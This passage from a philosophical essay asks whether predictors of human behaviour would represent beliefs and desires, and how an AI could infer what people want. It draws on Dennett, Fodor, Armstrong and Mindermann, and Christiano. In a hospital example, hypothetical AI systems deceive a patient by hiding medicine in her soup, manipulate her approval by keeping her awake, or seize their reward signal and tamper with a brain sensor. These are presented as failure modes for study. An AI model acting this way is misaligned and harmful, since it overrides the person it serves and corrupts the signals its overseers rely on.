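The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting which side came up more often, and then flipping it another 1,000 times. From the second batch, you can nearly always infer which side came up more often in the first, with only 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. The coin's bias fully explains why the batches resemble each other, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

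For Dennett's Martians the theorem holds trivially, because the exact state of every particle determines who won the match, along with everything else. The theorem implies that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but not that Bob has a separate variable for it, could compute it easily, or has any use for it.

Wentworth and Lorell also offer a less formal argument, which is more relevant to finite predictors. A natural latent contains the least information that a variable can contain while still fully explaining how the two observables are related. They therefore expect that a system that must pass information through a narrow channel to predict one thing from another will often represent natural latents. This is not a theorem, but ToMnet behaved in a similar way when the researchers penalized it for using information. The argument is a reason to expect that a neural predictor with limited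 capacity will represent beliefs, provided that beliefs meet the conditions for a natural latent.

### Whether beliefs and desires meet the conditions

Suppose a colleague believes the meeting is on Tuesday, and let *X*₁ be what she writes in an e-mail on Monday and *X*₂ be what she does on Tuesday morning. Her belief would meet the redundancy condition if you could infer it from either one alone, but often you can't. If she stays at home on Tuesday, she may think the meeting is on Wednesday, or she may know it is that day and have decided to avoid it. A single action usually reveals at most a combination of beliefs and desires.

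Wentworth and Lorell address a similar difficulty with dice by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the next 500 as the other, since a single roll gives very little evidence about whether a die is biased but 500 rolls give a lot. We can do the same with a person by comparing what she does in March with what she does in April. Either month is enough to show that she believes she lives in Leeds, understands English and prefers coffee to tea. By the theorem, any model that fully explains why her behaviour in the two months is similar must contain enough information to recover these facts, whatever vocabulary it uses.

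Her belief about Tuesday's meeting will be gone by April, so comparing different months won't work for it. We would have to compare things that depend on it at about the same time, such as what she says, what she writes in her diary and which bus she catches. This works well for a belief that shows up in many ways, but not for a passing thought that she never expresses. The theorem therefore applies best to settled beliefs and lasting tastes, and guarantees nothing about the rest.

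Mediation fails more obviously. Her behaviour in the two months is also alike because she has a limp and a habit of humming, which have nothing to do with what she believes or wants. But the theorem needs only redundancy from Alice's latent, and mediation only from Bob's, to show that Bob's latent determines Alice's. So a neural predictor's latents could include the limp and the humming, but would still have to carry the information about where she thinks she lives. Without mediation, though, her beliefs are not the most compact explanation of how the months are connected. The argument about narrow channels then supports representing a larger set of facts about her, which includes more than her beliefs and desires.

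The theorem has two further limits. First, it assumes that both models make the same predictions, but a good neural predictor would presumably predict some things that people can't. The theorem therefore applies at most to those aspects of a person's behaviour on which the predictor and her friends agree. Second, if several interpretations fit everything she would do, as the next section discusses, no one can tell from her behaviour which is correct. None of them is then redundant in the required sense, and only what they have in common is sure to be recoverable.

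### Structures in the head

A predictor might represent beliefs because they are a useful way to summarise what people do. That would fit Dennett's view, but Fodor's stronger realism also requires structures in the believer's own head that cause her behaviour.

Dennett once gave an example against this view, in which someone says of a chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is true and useful for anyone playing against the program, although no line of the program contains such a rule. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor replied that a rule like this may well be implicit in how a system works, but that the program has to represent the positions it is considering, because its moves result from operations on those representations. Similarly, he thought, when a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, something in her brain must represent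 the rain and help to move her hand.

Finding a state inside a predictor that represents someone's belief doesn't show that the person has a matching structure inside them. For example, ToMnet learned to predict agents' reports of where they took objects to be. But Rabinowitz and colleagues say that these reports didn't help cause the agents' movements and were just another output from the same internal memory. Dennett can say that the agents believed what they reported if attributing those beliefs to them is the best way to predict them. Fodor would want to know whether anything in the memory represented the objects' locations and guided the agents to them.

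One of Fodor's main arguments was that thoughts have parts that people can recombine. Anyone who can think that Ann loves Bill can also think that Bill loves Ann, and he explained this by supposing that both thoughts are built from the same symbols, as sentences are built from words. The mechanism that Prakash and colleagues found is somewhat similar. It stores separate labels for the character, the container and the drink, and a label copied from one story picks out the corresponding drink in another. A trained network can therefore develop reusable parts that nobody designed. But this network learned from sentences, which already have such parts, so it is poor evidence that brains work the same way.

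Fodor's and Dennett's views imply different things about a predictor trained on neurons. If Fodor is right, the brain already contains structures corresponding to beliefs, and a sufficiently detailed model of it will contain them too, even if nobody rewards the model for using less information. If only Dennett's weaker claim is true, a model might track every neuron and have no part that corresponds to a belief until limited capacity forced it to group brain states by the behavior they cause. To confirm Fodor's view, researchers would have to intervene in the brain itself or in a very accurate model of it. They would need to find a state they could change so that your colleague no longer believed the meeting was on Tuesday, stayed at home for that reason, and kept all her other beliefs.

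## Whether complete prediction settles what a person wants

Suppose an AI could tell you what your colleague would do and say in every situation she might face. It would have her complete policy, and it wouldn't need her beliefs and desires to predict her. But it still might not be able to work out what they were. Dennett thought that in some cases there would be nothing to work out, and two AI researchers later proved that, without further assumptions, any policy fits any set of desires.

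### Brown, Jones and Ella

Dennett extends his example of two people betting on frames of dots to two people, Brown and Jones, interpreting a woman called Ella. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires, but they simplify her differently and so disagree about some details. Each bets on what she will do next and expects to lose some of the time. When their bets differ, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does, and neither can find a pattern that would improve his bets. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

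Dennett says that even if Brown turns out to be right, it doesn't follow that he understood Ella better. Jones can treat the event as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. The details of the last moments before she acted would have favoured Brown, and someone with enough detail might have predicted the act earlier, but only by giving up the intentional stance and looking at the mechanism. Dennett accepts that some interpretations are simply wrong. You can tell when their defenders have to say, for example, that Ella didn't think the gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. But he thinks two interpretations could both predict well over the long run and still disagree about crucial cases, and that "nothing deeper would settle the issue".

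The American philosopher Donald Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation can fit a person, but he found this harmless. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Davidson compares interpretations to temperature scales. Air at 0° Celsius is also at 32° Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes from this that temperature isn't real. Dennett replies that the comparison fails because Brown and Jones make different bets, whereas Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same air never conflict.

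A realist such as Fodor would say that Ella either intended to kill herself or didn't, regardless of what anyone finds useful to say. Fodor and Lepore find it mysterious "how you could make facts out of stances". They say that only a megalomaniac could think the existence of mountains depends on whether he can say they exist.

An AI with Ella's complete policy would know what she was going to do, so it would not need to dismiss anything as noise. Dennett mentions in a footnote a case closer to the AI's position. Two people agree exactly about everything a machine will do, but think it is running different programs. On either account the machine sometimes makes errors, and they disagree about which actions are errors. Dennett says that the question of which program it is really running has no answer. If Brown and Jones both had the AI's predictions, they could disagree about Ella in the same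 way. They would know what she was going to do, but not whether she would be acting on her desires or against them.

### Splitting a policy into wants and ways of acting

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this worry into mathematics. They study attempts to work out what people want from what they do, which AI researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. To isolate the problem, they assume that the AI already knows the person's policy *π* perfectly. It then has to split the policy into two parts:

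- a *reward function R*, which says how much the person wants each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1;
- a *planner p*, which turns any reward function into a policy.

The planner covers everything that comes between wanting and doing, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and bad habits. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

Suppose a woman walks out into the rain and leaves her umbrella by the door. Three combinations of beliefs and desires fit what she did.

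| Interpretation | What she wants (reward) | How she acts (planner) |
|---|---|---|
| She forgot | To stay dry | Does what is best for her, except when something slips her mind |
| She likes rain | To get wet | Always does what is best for her |
| She wants nothing | Every outcome has a reward of zero | Leaves without the umbrella whatever the rewards are |

Finding out what she does in other situations doesn't settle what she wants, because either story can be extended to fit. Suppose you call after her that she has left her umbrella, and she says "Oh no, I forgot" and goes back for it. That rules out the simple version of the story on which she likes rain. But she might like rain until somebody mentions an umbrella, and then enjoy saying she forgot and fetching it. If you offer her a lift and she accepts, we can add that she likes lifts. We can keep adding likes until her reward function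 gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. On this story, she always gets exactly what she wants. The story on which she wants nothing is even easier to extend, because the planner can contain the whole policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy *π* and every reward function, some planner produces *π* from that reward function. One such planner produces *π* whatever reward function it is given. So even complete knowledge of what a person would do does not rule out any account of what she wants.

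They distinguish this from two milder problems. One is that you can multiply all the rewards by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing which actions are best. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way (*F* = 1.8*C* + 32), so Davidson's comparison fits this problem. The other is that someone who always does what is best for her may have shown too little of what she wants, which you can solve by watching her in more environments. Neither point resolves the umbrella case. "She forgot" and "she likes rain" differ on whether she made a mistake, so they are not two scales for one quantity. More observations won't settle which is right unless you already know something about how she makes mistakes.

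### Why the simplest split may be an absurd one

Scientists often face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. As before, *K* stands for the length of the shortest program that produces something. If you have a planner and a reward function that fit a person, you can get her policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. So for every pair that fits,

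*K*(*π*) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *a small constant*.

If you have the policy, you can also build the pair on which she wants nothing. You set all the rewards to zero and make the planner ignore them, which again takes only a short instruction. Writing *p*<sub>*π*</sub> for that planner,

*K*(*p*<sub>*π*</sub>, 0) ≤ *K*(*π*) + *another small constant*.

Together these show that no split can be much simpler than either the one in which she wants nothing or the one in which she wants to do exactly what she does.

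A sensible split that is "not much simpler" than the absurd ones could still be far more probable, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's probability for every extra bit. If the sensible split were only 20 bits shorter, it would be about a million times more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to show that the sensible split is longer, which they conjecture but don't prove. Their main argument is that a sensible split must include how far each of a person's choices departs from what she really wants, and that her policy doesn't contain this information. For instance, experimenters found that thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people would pay in each case, but a sensible split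 must also include what the chocolate was worth to them.

They add that people's judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This is good evidence that no short formula captures everything we think about rationality. But people hardly ever disagree about whether someone who says "Oh no, I forgot" has forgotten, so the variation doesn't show that a sensible account of ordinary cases must be long.

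Reversing both a person's desires and the way she acts on them also leaves her behaviour unchanged. A woman who wants to stay dry and always does what is best for her behaves the same as a woman who wants to get wet and always does what is worst for her. The two descriptions are equally simple, apart from a couple of minus signs. One could defend Davidson here by comparing the reversal to a change of temperature scale. Anders Celsius originally put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100, but he was measuring the same thing that we measure. Similarly, if a state always steers a person away from getting wet, calling it a "desire to get wet" with a perverse planner may only be an odd way of describing an aversion. The danger is that someone will read the reversed scale as the ordinary one, as an AI would if it took away the woman's umbrella because it thought she would be pleased to get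 wet.

### An unlimited computer with a complete table

More data and computing power might not be enough to work out what a person wants. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an "easy goal inference problem" in which you have unlimited computing power and a table of what a human being would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human being wants. Christiano thought this problem remained wide open, even for a simple creature in a toy universe.

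He argues that this is difficult because we normally improve a model by making it more accurate, and a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces what she does. A perfect model of the woman in the rain would reproduce her forgetting the umbrella. To do better than she does, an AI has to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and it can't do that through accuracy alone.

A crude account of mistakes may be good enough for narrow tasks. If a driver is trying to get somewhere, you can treat a wrong turning as a slip. Christiano doubts that this would work for designing a city or running a company. He says that people are not rational agents with a little random error added, and that what the human brain is really optimising is most likely something like reproductive success. Few people would accept that as a description of what they want. He also thinks that progress in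 cognitive science is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it, which is close to what Dennett says about Ella.

### What the mechanism adds

A neural predictor contains more information than a policy, because it also models how the brain produces the behaviour. *Learning human preferences* calls knowledge of a system's complete policy "black-box" knowledge and distinguishes it from "white-box" access to what is inside the system.

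Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show how white-box access could help. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he might have. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards.

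Alice may have called because she wants the money, or because she is attracted to Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but either could have led her to call. If she wants the money, she might be running a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants Bob to win, the program might estimate that chance from his behaviour and call if it is below one half. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could read the program would know which motive she had.

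However, this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for Alice's chance of winning. A brain has no such labels, so a neural predictor would have to work out what each state stands for. It could do this partly by testing. If it gave Alice stronger cards and the state went up, that would suggest that the state tracks the strength of her hand. A sceptic could say that Alice has the rules backwards, takes strong hands for weak ones and is trying to lose. But then the same confusion should affect what she says about other people's hands and which cards she is pleased to see. If it didn't, the sceptic would have to explain away each of these separately, and his interpretation would soon seem as strained as the claim that Ella took the bullets for chocolates.

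The same kind of test would help explain why the woman left without the umbrella. A neural predictor could check whether anything in her brain represented the umbrella as she reached the door, and whether she would have taken it if something had. If nothing represented it, the mechanism would rule out some explanations that her behaviour left open, such as that she considered the umbrella and decided to get wet.

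Complete prediction doesn't rule out every competing account of what a person wants. Even researchers who could watch a fruit fly's neurons had to assume what the fly was trying to do before they could identify its goal signal. A person's preferences may also correspond to no single part of her brain, so that we could only calculate them from many parts at once. The predictor would then need to know which calculation to use, and it would not find that in the brain.

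The mechanism in a person's brain might also reveal desires that no behaviour would. A man might have always wanted to leave his family's business, but buried the wish so deeply that he would never act on it or admit to it. He would behave in every situation exactly as a contented man would. If a neural predictor found a state in his brain that represented leaving, and that something else always suppressed, Fodor could say that he wanted to leave. Dennett's definition of a believer seems to count the two men as alike, since the same interpretation predicts both. Most people would probably agree with Fodor, though it is hard to be sure that a wish could be real and make no difference to anything the man would ever do or say.

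### Choosing among the splits that remain

People infer one another's desires all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we did not learn from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. They connect this with David Hume's view that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. In the umbrella case, the extra premise might be that people usually mean it when they say "Oh no", or that hardly anyone wants to arrive at work soaked.

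Dennett's intentional stance already contains such assumptions, because we start from the beliefs and desires a person ought to have and assume that she acts on them. This excludes the woman who wants nothing and the woman who always does what is worst for her. One could go further and say that these assumptions are part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. Fodor and Lepore reply to a similar argument about belief. Suppose that, by definition, nobody has beliefs unless most of them are true. A creature might still have what they call "shmeliefs", which work exactly as beliefs do except that no definition requires most of them to be true. We can't learn from a definition whether we have beliefs or shmeliefs. By the same reasoning, defining desires as whatever a fairly rational person acts on would not show that the woman in the rain is fairly rational.

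The assumptions also need to be about the right kind of mistake. A common one is that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them. Suppose the woman forgets her umbrella on nine rainy days out of ten. If *u* stands for value, the assumption implies that

*e*<sup>*u*(leave it) − *u*(take it)</sup> = 9,

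so leaving the umbrella must be worth about 2.2 units more to her than taking it. The more forgetful she is, the more she seems to love the rain. The assumption works for random slips, but it fails when people make the same mistake again and again.

One way to find out what a person wants is to ask her. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the difficulty of identifying rewards from demonstrations when it compares them with learning from feedback. Asking is a great improvement in practice, but her answers are also part of her policy, and someone has to decide how they relate to what she wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that any method for inferring a person's reward function from feedback has to assume some model of how people form preferences. They tested whether they could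 influence people to express preferences in a way that fits the model better. This may make the inference more reliable, but it still depends on the assumption.

Armstrong later proposed relying on the person's own thoughts. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, his plan starts from "partial preferences", simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental model the person was using when she made it. If the woman pictures herself dripping in a meeting and shudders, that is a partial preference for being dry. An AI would combine these judgements into a single utility function, giving priority to her preferences about her preferences. This uses the information that a neural predictor has and a policy lacks. But the rule for combining the judgements is another normative assumption, and people who chose different rules could reach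 different conclusions about what the woman wants.

The theorem shows that an AI could predict the woman perfectly and still have no grounds for choosing between "she forgot her umbrella" and "she likes rain". It doesn't show that people lack desires. She may well have forgotten her umbrella, and there may be a fact about this that her policy alone doesn't reveal. Even if desires aren't needed to predict her, they still matter to someone who wants to know what would be good for her.

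### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether it makes sense to credit a system with goals at all. They compare two kinds of description. A *device* simply reacts to its inputs, while an *agent* does what best serves some goal, with occasional errors. For each kind, they calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be, averaged over many possible devices or many possible goals. If *D* is the result for devices and *G* the result for agents, and neither kind is more likely at the start, then by Bayes' rule

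*P*(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

The average for agents is *G* = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *w*<sub>*u*</sub> *π*<sub>*u*</sub>(behaviour), where *w*<sub>*u*</sub> is the initial weight of goal *u* and *π*<sub>*u*</sub>(behaviour) is the probability that an agent with that goal would behave this way. The average for devices has the same form.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device that moves according to what is in front of it and the direction of its last move, or as an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are negative logarithms of probabilities, so lower is better.

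| What the triangle does | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
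| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

A gap of *d* between the scores corresponds to odds of *e*<sup>*d*</sup> to 1, so the direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The long route to the blue balloon shows that the method can recognise a goal that a system pursues badly. But the method recognised a change of goal only when the researchers had allowed for one in advance. When they hadn't, the agent's score on the path where the goal changed rose to 92.1, which is worse than the device's.

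This answers the suggestion that the woman in the rain wants nothing. If a goal predicts her reactions more briefly than a list of them would, the evidence favours the goal. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo. It only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its connection strengths.

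The method gets this result by assuming that agents are approximately rational, one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. The result also depends on which programs count as devices. If every possible program does, then one of them contains a goal and a method for pursuing it. Describing the system as a device then adds at most the length of that method, so the odds in favour of an agent have a fixed upper limit, however long you watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for taking a long time to run. But their scheme doesn't penalise agents for planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose a handicap for agents to compensate. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows.

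### Preferences from a physical description

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from the Martians' kind of description. His world is a grid of cells, like the Game of Life, in which nothing is labelled as an agent. He wants a formula for working out what any arrangement of cells prefers. He reverses Dennett's intentional stance by inferring goals from a physical description.

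Let *s* be an arrangement of cells that exists at a certain time, and let *u* be a utility function, which gives a number to every possible history of the world. The formula treats *u* as a hypothesis about why *s* is there, namely that somebody who wanted to maximise *u* chose it. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*u* | *s*) = *P*(*s* | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(*s*).

The term *P*(*s* | *u*) is high if *s* is especially good at bringing about what *u* values. If many other arrangements would do just as well, the probability is spread among them, so it is low for each. That is why we don't say that things want to increase disorder, which increases whether they are there or not. The term *P*(*u*) gives less weight to complicated goals, so it counts against a utility function made to fit whatever the thing does.

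Oesterheld doesn't then pick the most probable utility function. He defines how well a history *h* goes for *s* as an average over all of them:

*U*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *P*(*u* | *s*) × *u*(*h*).

Suppose the formula gave a probability of 0.7 that the woman values dryness, 0.2 that she values rain and 0.1 that she doesn't care. If a satisfied desire counts as 1 and an unsatisfied one as 0, a dry walk to work scores 0.7 for her and a wet one scores 0.2. The formula should find that a stone almost certainly doesn't care, so nothing that happens to it would count for much.

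The formula shows that one can define preferences for a purely physical object, given the two probability distributions. But it handles mistakes badly. The woman's forgetfulness makes her worse at staying dry, which lowers *P*(*s* | *u*) for the goal of dryness, so her lapse counts as evidence that she cares less about it. The formula also seems to make little use of the brain's mechanism. Two brains that would do the same things in every situation are equally good at bringing about any goal in the outside world. If the Alice who wants money and an Alice who wants Bob would always behave the same way, the formula would presumably give them the same preferences about the outside world.

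Oesterheld acknowledges that nobody could compute the formula, that it would require information about every particle, and that trivial objects with trivial preferences might dominate the sum of everybody's welfare. He also says the choice of *P*(*u*) is ultimately subjective. A Laplacean predictor would have the information and the computing power but would still have to make that choice.

Oesterheld's view of what the probabilities mean is close to Dennett's. He says that there is no "actual utility" behind his average, because the physical structure is all that exists. Normally, if you think there is a 70% chance that someone wants to stay dry, you think that there is a fact about it and that you might be wrong. His formula could give weight to both Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella, and on his view no further discovery about her would show that one of them had been right.

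## What an AI that respects preferences would have to keep

A woman in hospital has a serious infection, and a nurse brings her an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it. She refuses to take it because she believes the capsule is poison and she wants to live and go home to her daughter. Suppose an AI runs the ward, has a detailed neural model of her, and predicted the refusal.

Suppose a woman doesn't realize that a capsule is an antibiotic, and an AI predicts that she will refuse it when a nurse offers it. The prediction doesn't determine what the AI should do next. The AI could take the capsule away, crush it into her soup, frighten her into swallowing it, or show her that it is an antibiotic. Most people would say that only the last option respects her, because she is wrong about the capsule but not about what she wants. If she knew what the capsule was and refused it because it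 would make her too drowsy to talk to her daughter, she would not be making that mistake. The nurse might see the same shake of the head in both cases. So respecting her seems to require separating her mistake from her aim, which people do with the concepts of belief and desire. Some AI designs draw this distinction explicitly, and others try to do without it.

### Correcting her beliefs and keeping her aims

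The most direct design uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the patient believes and wants. In an *assistance game*, the AI also tries to help her while still learning what her rewards are. The computer scientists Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, among others, have developed and defended this approach.

Suppose that recovering is worth 10 to the patient, staying ill is worth 0 and being poisoned is worth −100, and that she is 90% sure the capsule is poison. For her, taking it has an expected value of

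0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89,

so she refuses. The AI can keep her values and replace her probabilities with its own. If it thinks that the drug kills one patient in 100,000, taking the capsule is worth

0.00001 × (−100) + 0.99999 × 10 ≈ 10.

An AI that ignored the woman's beliefs would misread her preferences. Suppose it models her as noisily rational, with choice probabilities proportional to *e*<sup>0.1 × value</sup>. Under this model, a woman who knew the capsule was an antibiotic would refuse it about 27% of the time, and five refusals in a row would happen about once in 700 runs of five offers. After five refusals, an AI that assumed she knew would start to suspect that she liked being ill. It might then withhold the antibiotic, thinking that this would help her.

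A person's behaviour alone doesn't show which wants, and which ways of acting on them, produced it, so this design needs assumptions about the mistakes people make. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. For example, people overestimate dramatic dangers, possibly because they judge from the few cases that come to mind. If the patient had just read about a nurse who poisoned people, the AI should expect her to make this mistake. It should also give more weight to decisions she has thought about for longer. This is still an assumption, but it is better than a general preference for simple explanations because psychologists can test whether people err in these ways.

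An accurate neural model creates a different problem for assistance games. The AI in such a game consults the person because it is unsure what she wants. If it can already predict her answer to every question, it learns nothing by asking. It may then calculate that the antibiotic is worth 10 to her and put it in the soup without telling her. The AI could also count her wish not to be tricked. If being tricked is worth −50 to her, hiding the antibiotic in the soup totals −40, and explaining is the better option. But her right to decide would then be one more quantity for the AI to estimate, and an AI that estimated it too low would overrule her.

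### Going by what she would choose or approve of

A simpler AI would do whatever the patient chose, so it would take the capsule away, and she might die of her infection. This design doesn't distinguish her mistake from her aim, but it keeps her veto, which protects her if the AI is wrong about the capsule. Anyone who worries more about AI systems overruling people than about people's own errors has a reason to defend it.

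Other designs rely on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of an AI's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the AI to give answers with high predicted ratings. The method has been central to training language models as assistants, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the raters' beliefs. But the patient would gladly approve of a bowl of soup whether it contained the hidden antibiotic or only a painkiller that masked her symptoms while the infection spread.

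In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth describes an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where they see mass graves in the news, but not to worlds where the killings went unreported, because they don't notice those killings. The AI concludes that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. Rating the AI's actions instead of their results would help only if the raters could foresee the consequences. Someone who lived before modern science, for example, couldn't have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering.

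The AI could also change what the patient approves of, for example by keeping her awake until she agreed to anything. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that gets its way by shaping what they want.

An obvious repair is to go by what she would approve of if she were better informed. A neural predictor could try to find this out in two ways. It could find the state in its model that amounts to her belief about the capsule, change only that state, and see what the model did. That requires a belief that can be picked out and changed separately, which Ramsey, Stich and Garon doubted. Alternatively, it could feed the model the sights and sounds of a pharmacist explaining what the capsule is and record its answer, without having to pick out a belief. But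 a persuasive liar might get the same answer, so somebody must choose words that would inform her, and that depends on whether the words are true and whether she would understand them.

### Asking a simulated patient

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took the idea of simulating a person much further. *Indirect normativity* is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), Christiano proposes specifying a mathematical model of one person's brain and an environment in which that person could spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever the person would decide on. This definition can be exact even if nobody can compute the result, just as there is an exact number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰.

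In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano says the process would probably just output a number, which the AI would try to control, so the person would not have to write down a complete set of values. The brain model would be a program that a search had selected because it explained brain-scan data, so nobody would have to identify which brain states were desires. The AI would not have to run the program as long as it could reason about what the output would be.

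For our patient, a modest version might simulate her for a week in a quiet room with a pharmacology textbook and then ask whether she would take the capsule. This keeps her own way of changing her mind and any values that nobody thought to list. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* likes Christiano's design because it takes less of a stand on what values ultimately are. Christiano did not think it was an adequate solution. He claimed only that it was the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences.

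To set up the simulation, the designers already have to judge which influences on the patient count as errors. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. One reason to leave hunger out is that people are less charitable and think less clearly when they are hungry, but knowing what hunger is like may be part of why they care about others. The patient's fever may be making her suspicious, and if the designers remove it, they have decided that the suspicion it causes is not really hers. They also have to decide how long to run the simulation, and hardly anyone has strong intuitions about that.

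The simulated person may also change in ways that have nothing to do with learning the facts. One critic in the discussion imagines having to spend the rest of your life in a box working out whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer, and suggests that after ten years you might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and could make the surroundings pleasant and create company. He also conceded that if he discovered he was in a hypothetical situation, he would probably change his views about how much people in such situations matter. A simulated patient who made the same discovery might say yes because she no longer had a body that could be poisoned.

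That makes it hard to avoid interpreting the answer. If the simulated patient says yes, it matters whether she understood the question and meant what she said, or was bored, spiteful or convinced that nothing was at stake. Designers can stipulate that the AI should take her output at face value, but they are then assuming that it will express her considered judgement. To justify that assumption, they would have to think about what she would believe and want in the simulation.

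Beliefs and desires also help in guessing the result. Christiano expects an AI that reasons as well as we do to avoid anything we suspect the simulated person would object to, such as torture. A critic points out that one could replace the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing them. The definition would pick out the same goal, but an AI that couldn't break the code would learn nothing about torture from it and would have to rely on what it knew about people from other sources. Even with the full brain data, a finite AI has a milder form of this problem, because it may not be able to run the simulation. The most practical way to guess what the patient would say after a week's thought may be to notice that she wants to live and would learn that the capsule was safe.

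*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano leaves the hard work to imaginary people. It proposes using neuroscience to find the procedure by which people make decisions, improving that procedure by its own standards, and giving the result to the AI. This avoids the box, but to improve a person's procedure by its own standards, a neuroscientist would have to find out what it was meant to achieve and where it went wrong.

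### Aiming at a state of her brain

An AI could stop asking what the patient prefers and aim at something it can measure. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would continually record a person's pleasure. He was working in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that pleasure is what makes a life good. Philosophers who still think so are the most likely to defend an AI that aims at pleasure. If researchers found a pattern of brain activity that accompanied feeling well, the AI could choose whichever treatment would produce the most of it over the rest of the patient's life. Researchers would probably have to find the pattern by asking people how they felt, but afterwards the AI could use it without considering what anyone believed or wanted.

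This design handles part of the hospital case well. The AI gives the patient the antibiotic because she will feel better for years if she recovers. The design also works for patients who can't choose, such as newborn babies. But the AI counts the patient's refusal only for the distress that goes with it, so it would hide the antibiotic in her soup if that upset her less than an argument would. And if an electrode in her brain would produce more of the pattern, the AI would have no reason to send her home to her daughter.

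Robert Nozick, who suggested the Martian example to Dennett, also imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in for life, which suggests that they want more than to feel as if their lives were going well. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* notes a related danger, that AI systems whose only goal is to maximise a reward signal may take control of the signal. An AI meant to raise a reading from the patient's brain might similarly tamper with the sensor.

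A convinced follower of Bentham can accept the electrode and call us squeamish. On that theory of what is good for the patient, the AI might be doing her good, but it would no longer be trying to respect her preferences.

### What her wishes are about

The first design replaced the patient's probabilities with the AI's, which works only if both sets of probabilities are about the same thing. Wentworth thinks ensuring this is the hard part. He argues that what people value mostly depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, illnesses and other people's happiness.

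It is hard to specify what such values are about. You care about how things are, not only about how they seem to you. If a friend disappeared ten years ago, you may hope he is living happily somewhere, even though you will never find out. Yet you don't care about the positions of his molecules as such, and people had values long before anyone had heard of molecules. You care about the real world as your concepts divide it up, and some of those concepts may not match anything in it. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are.

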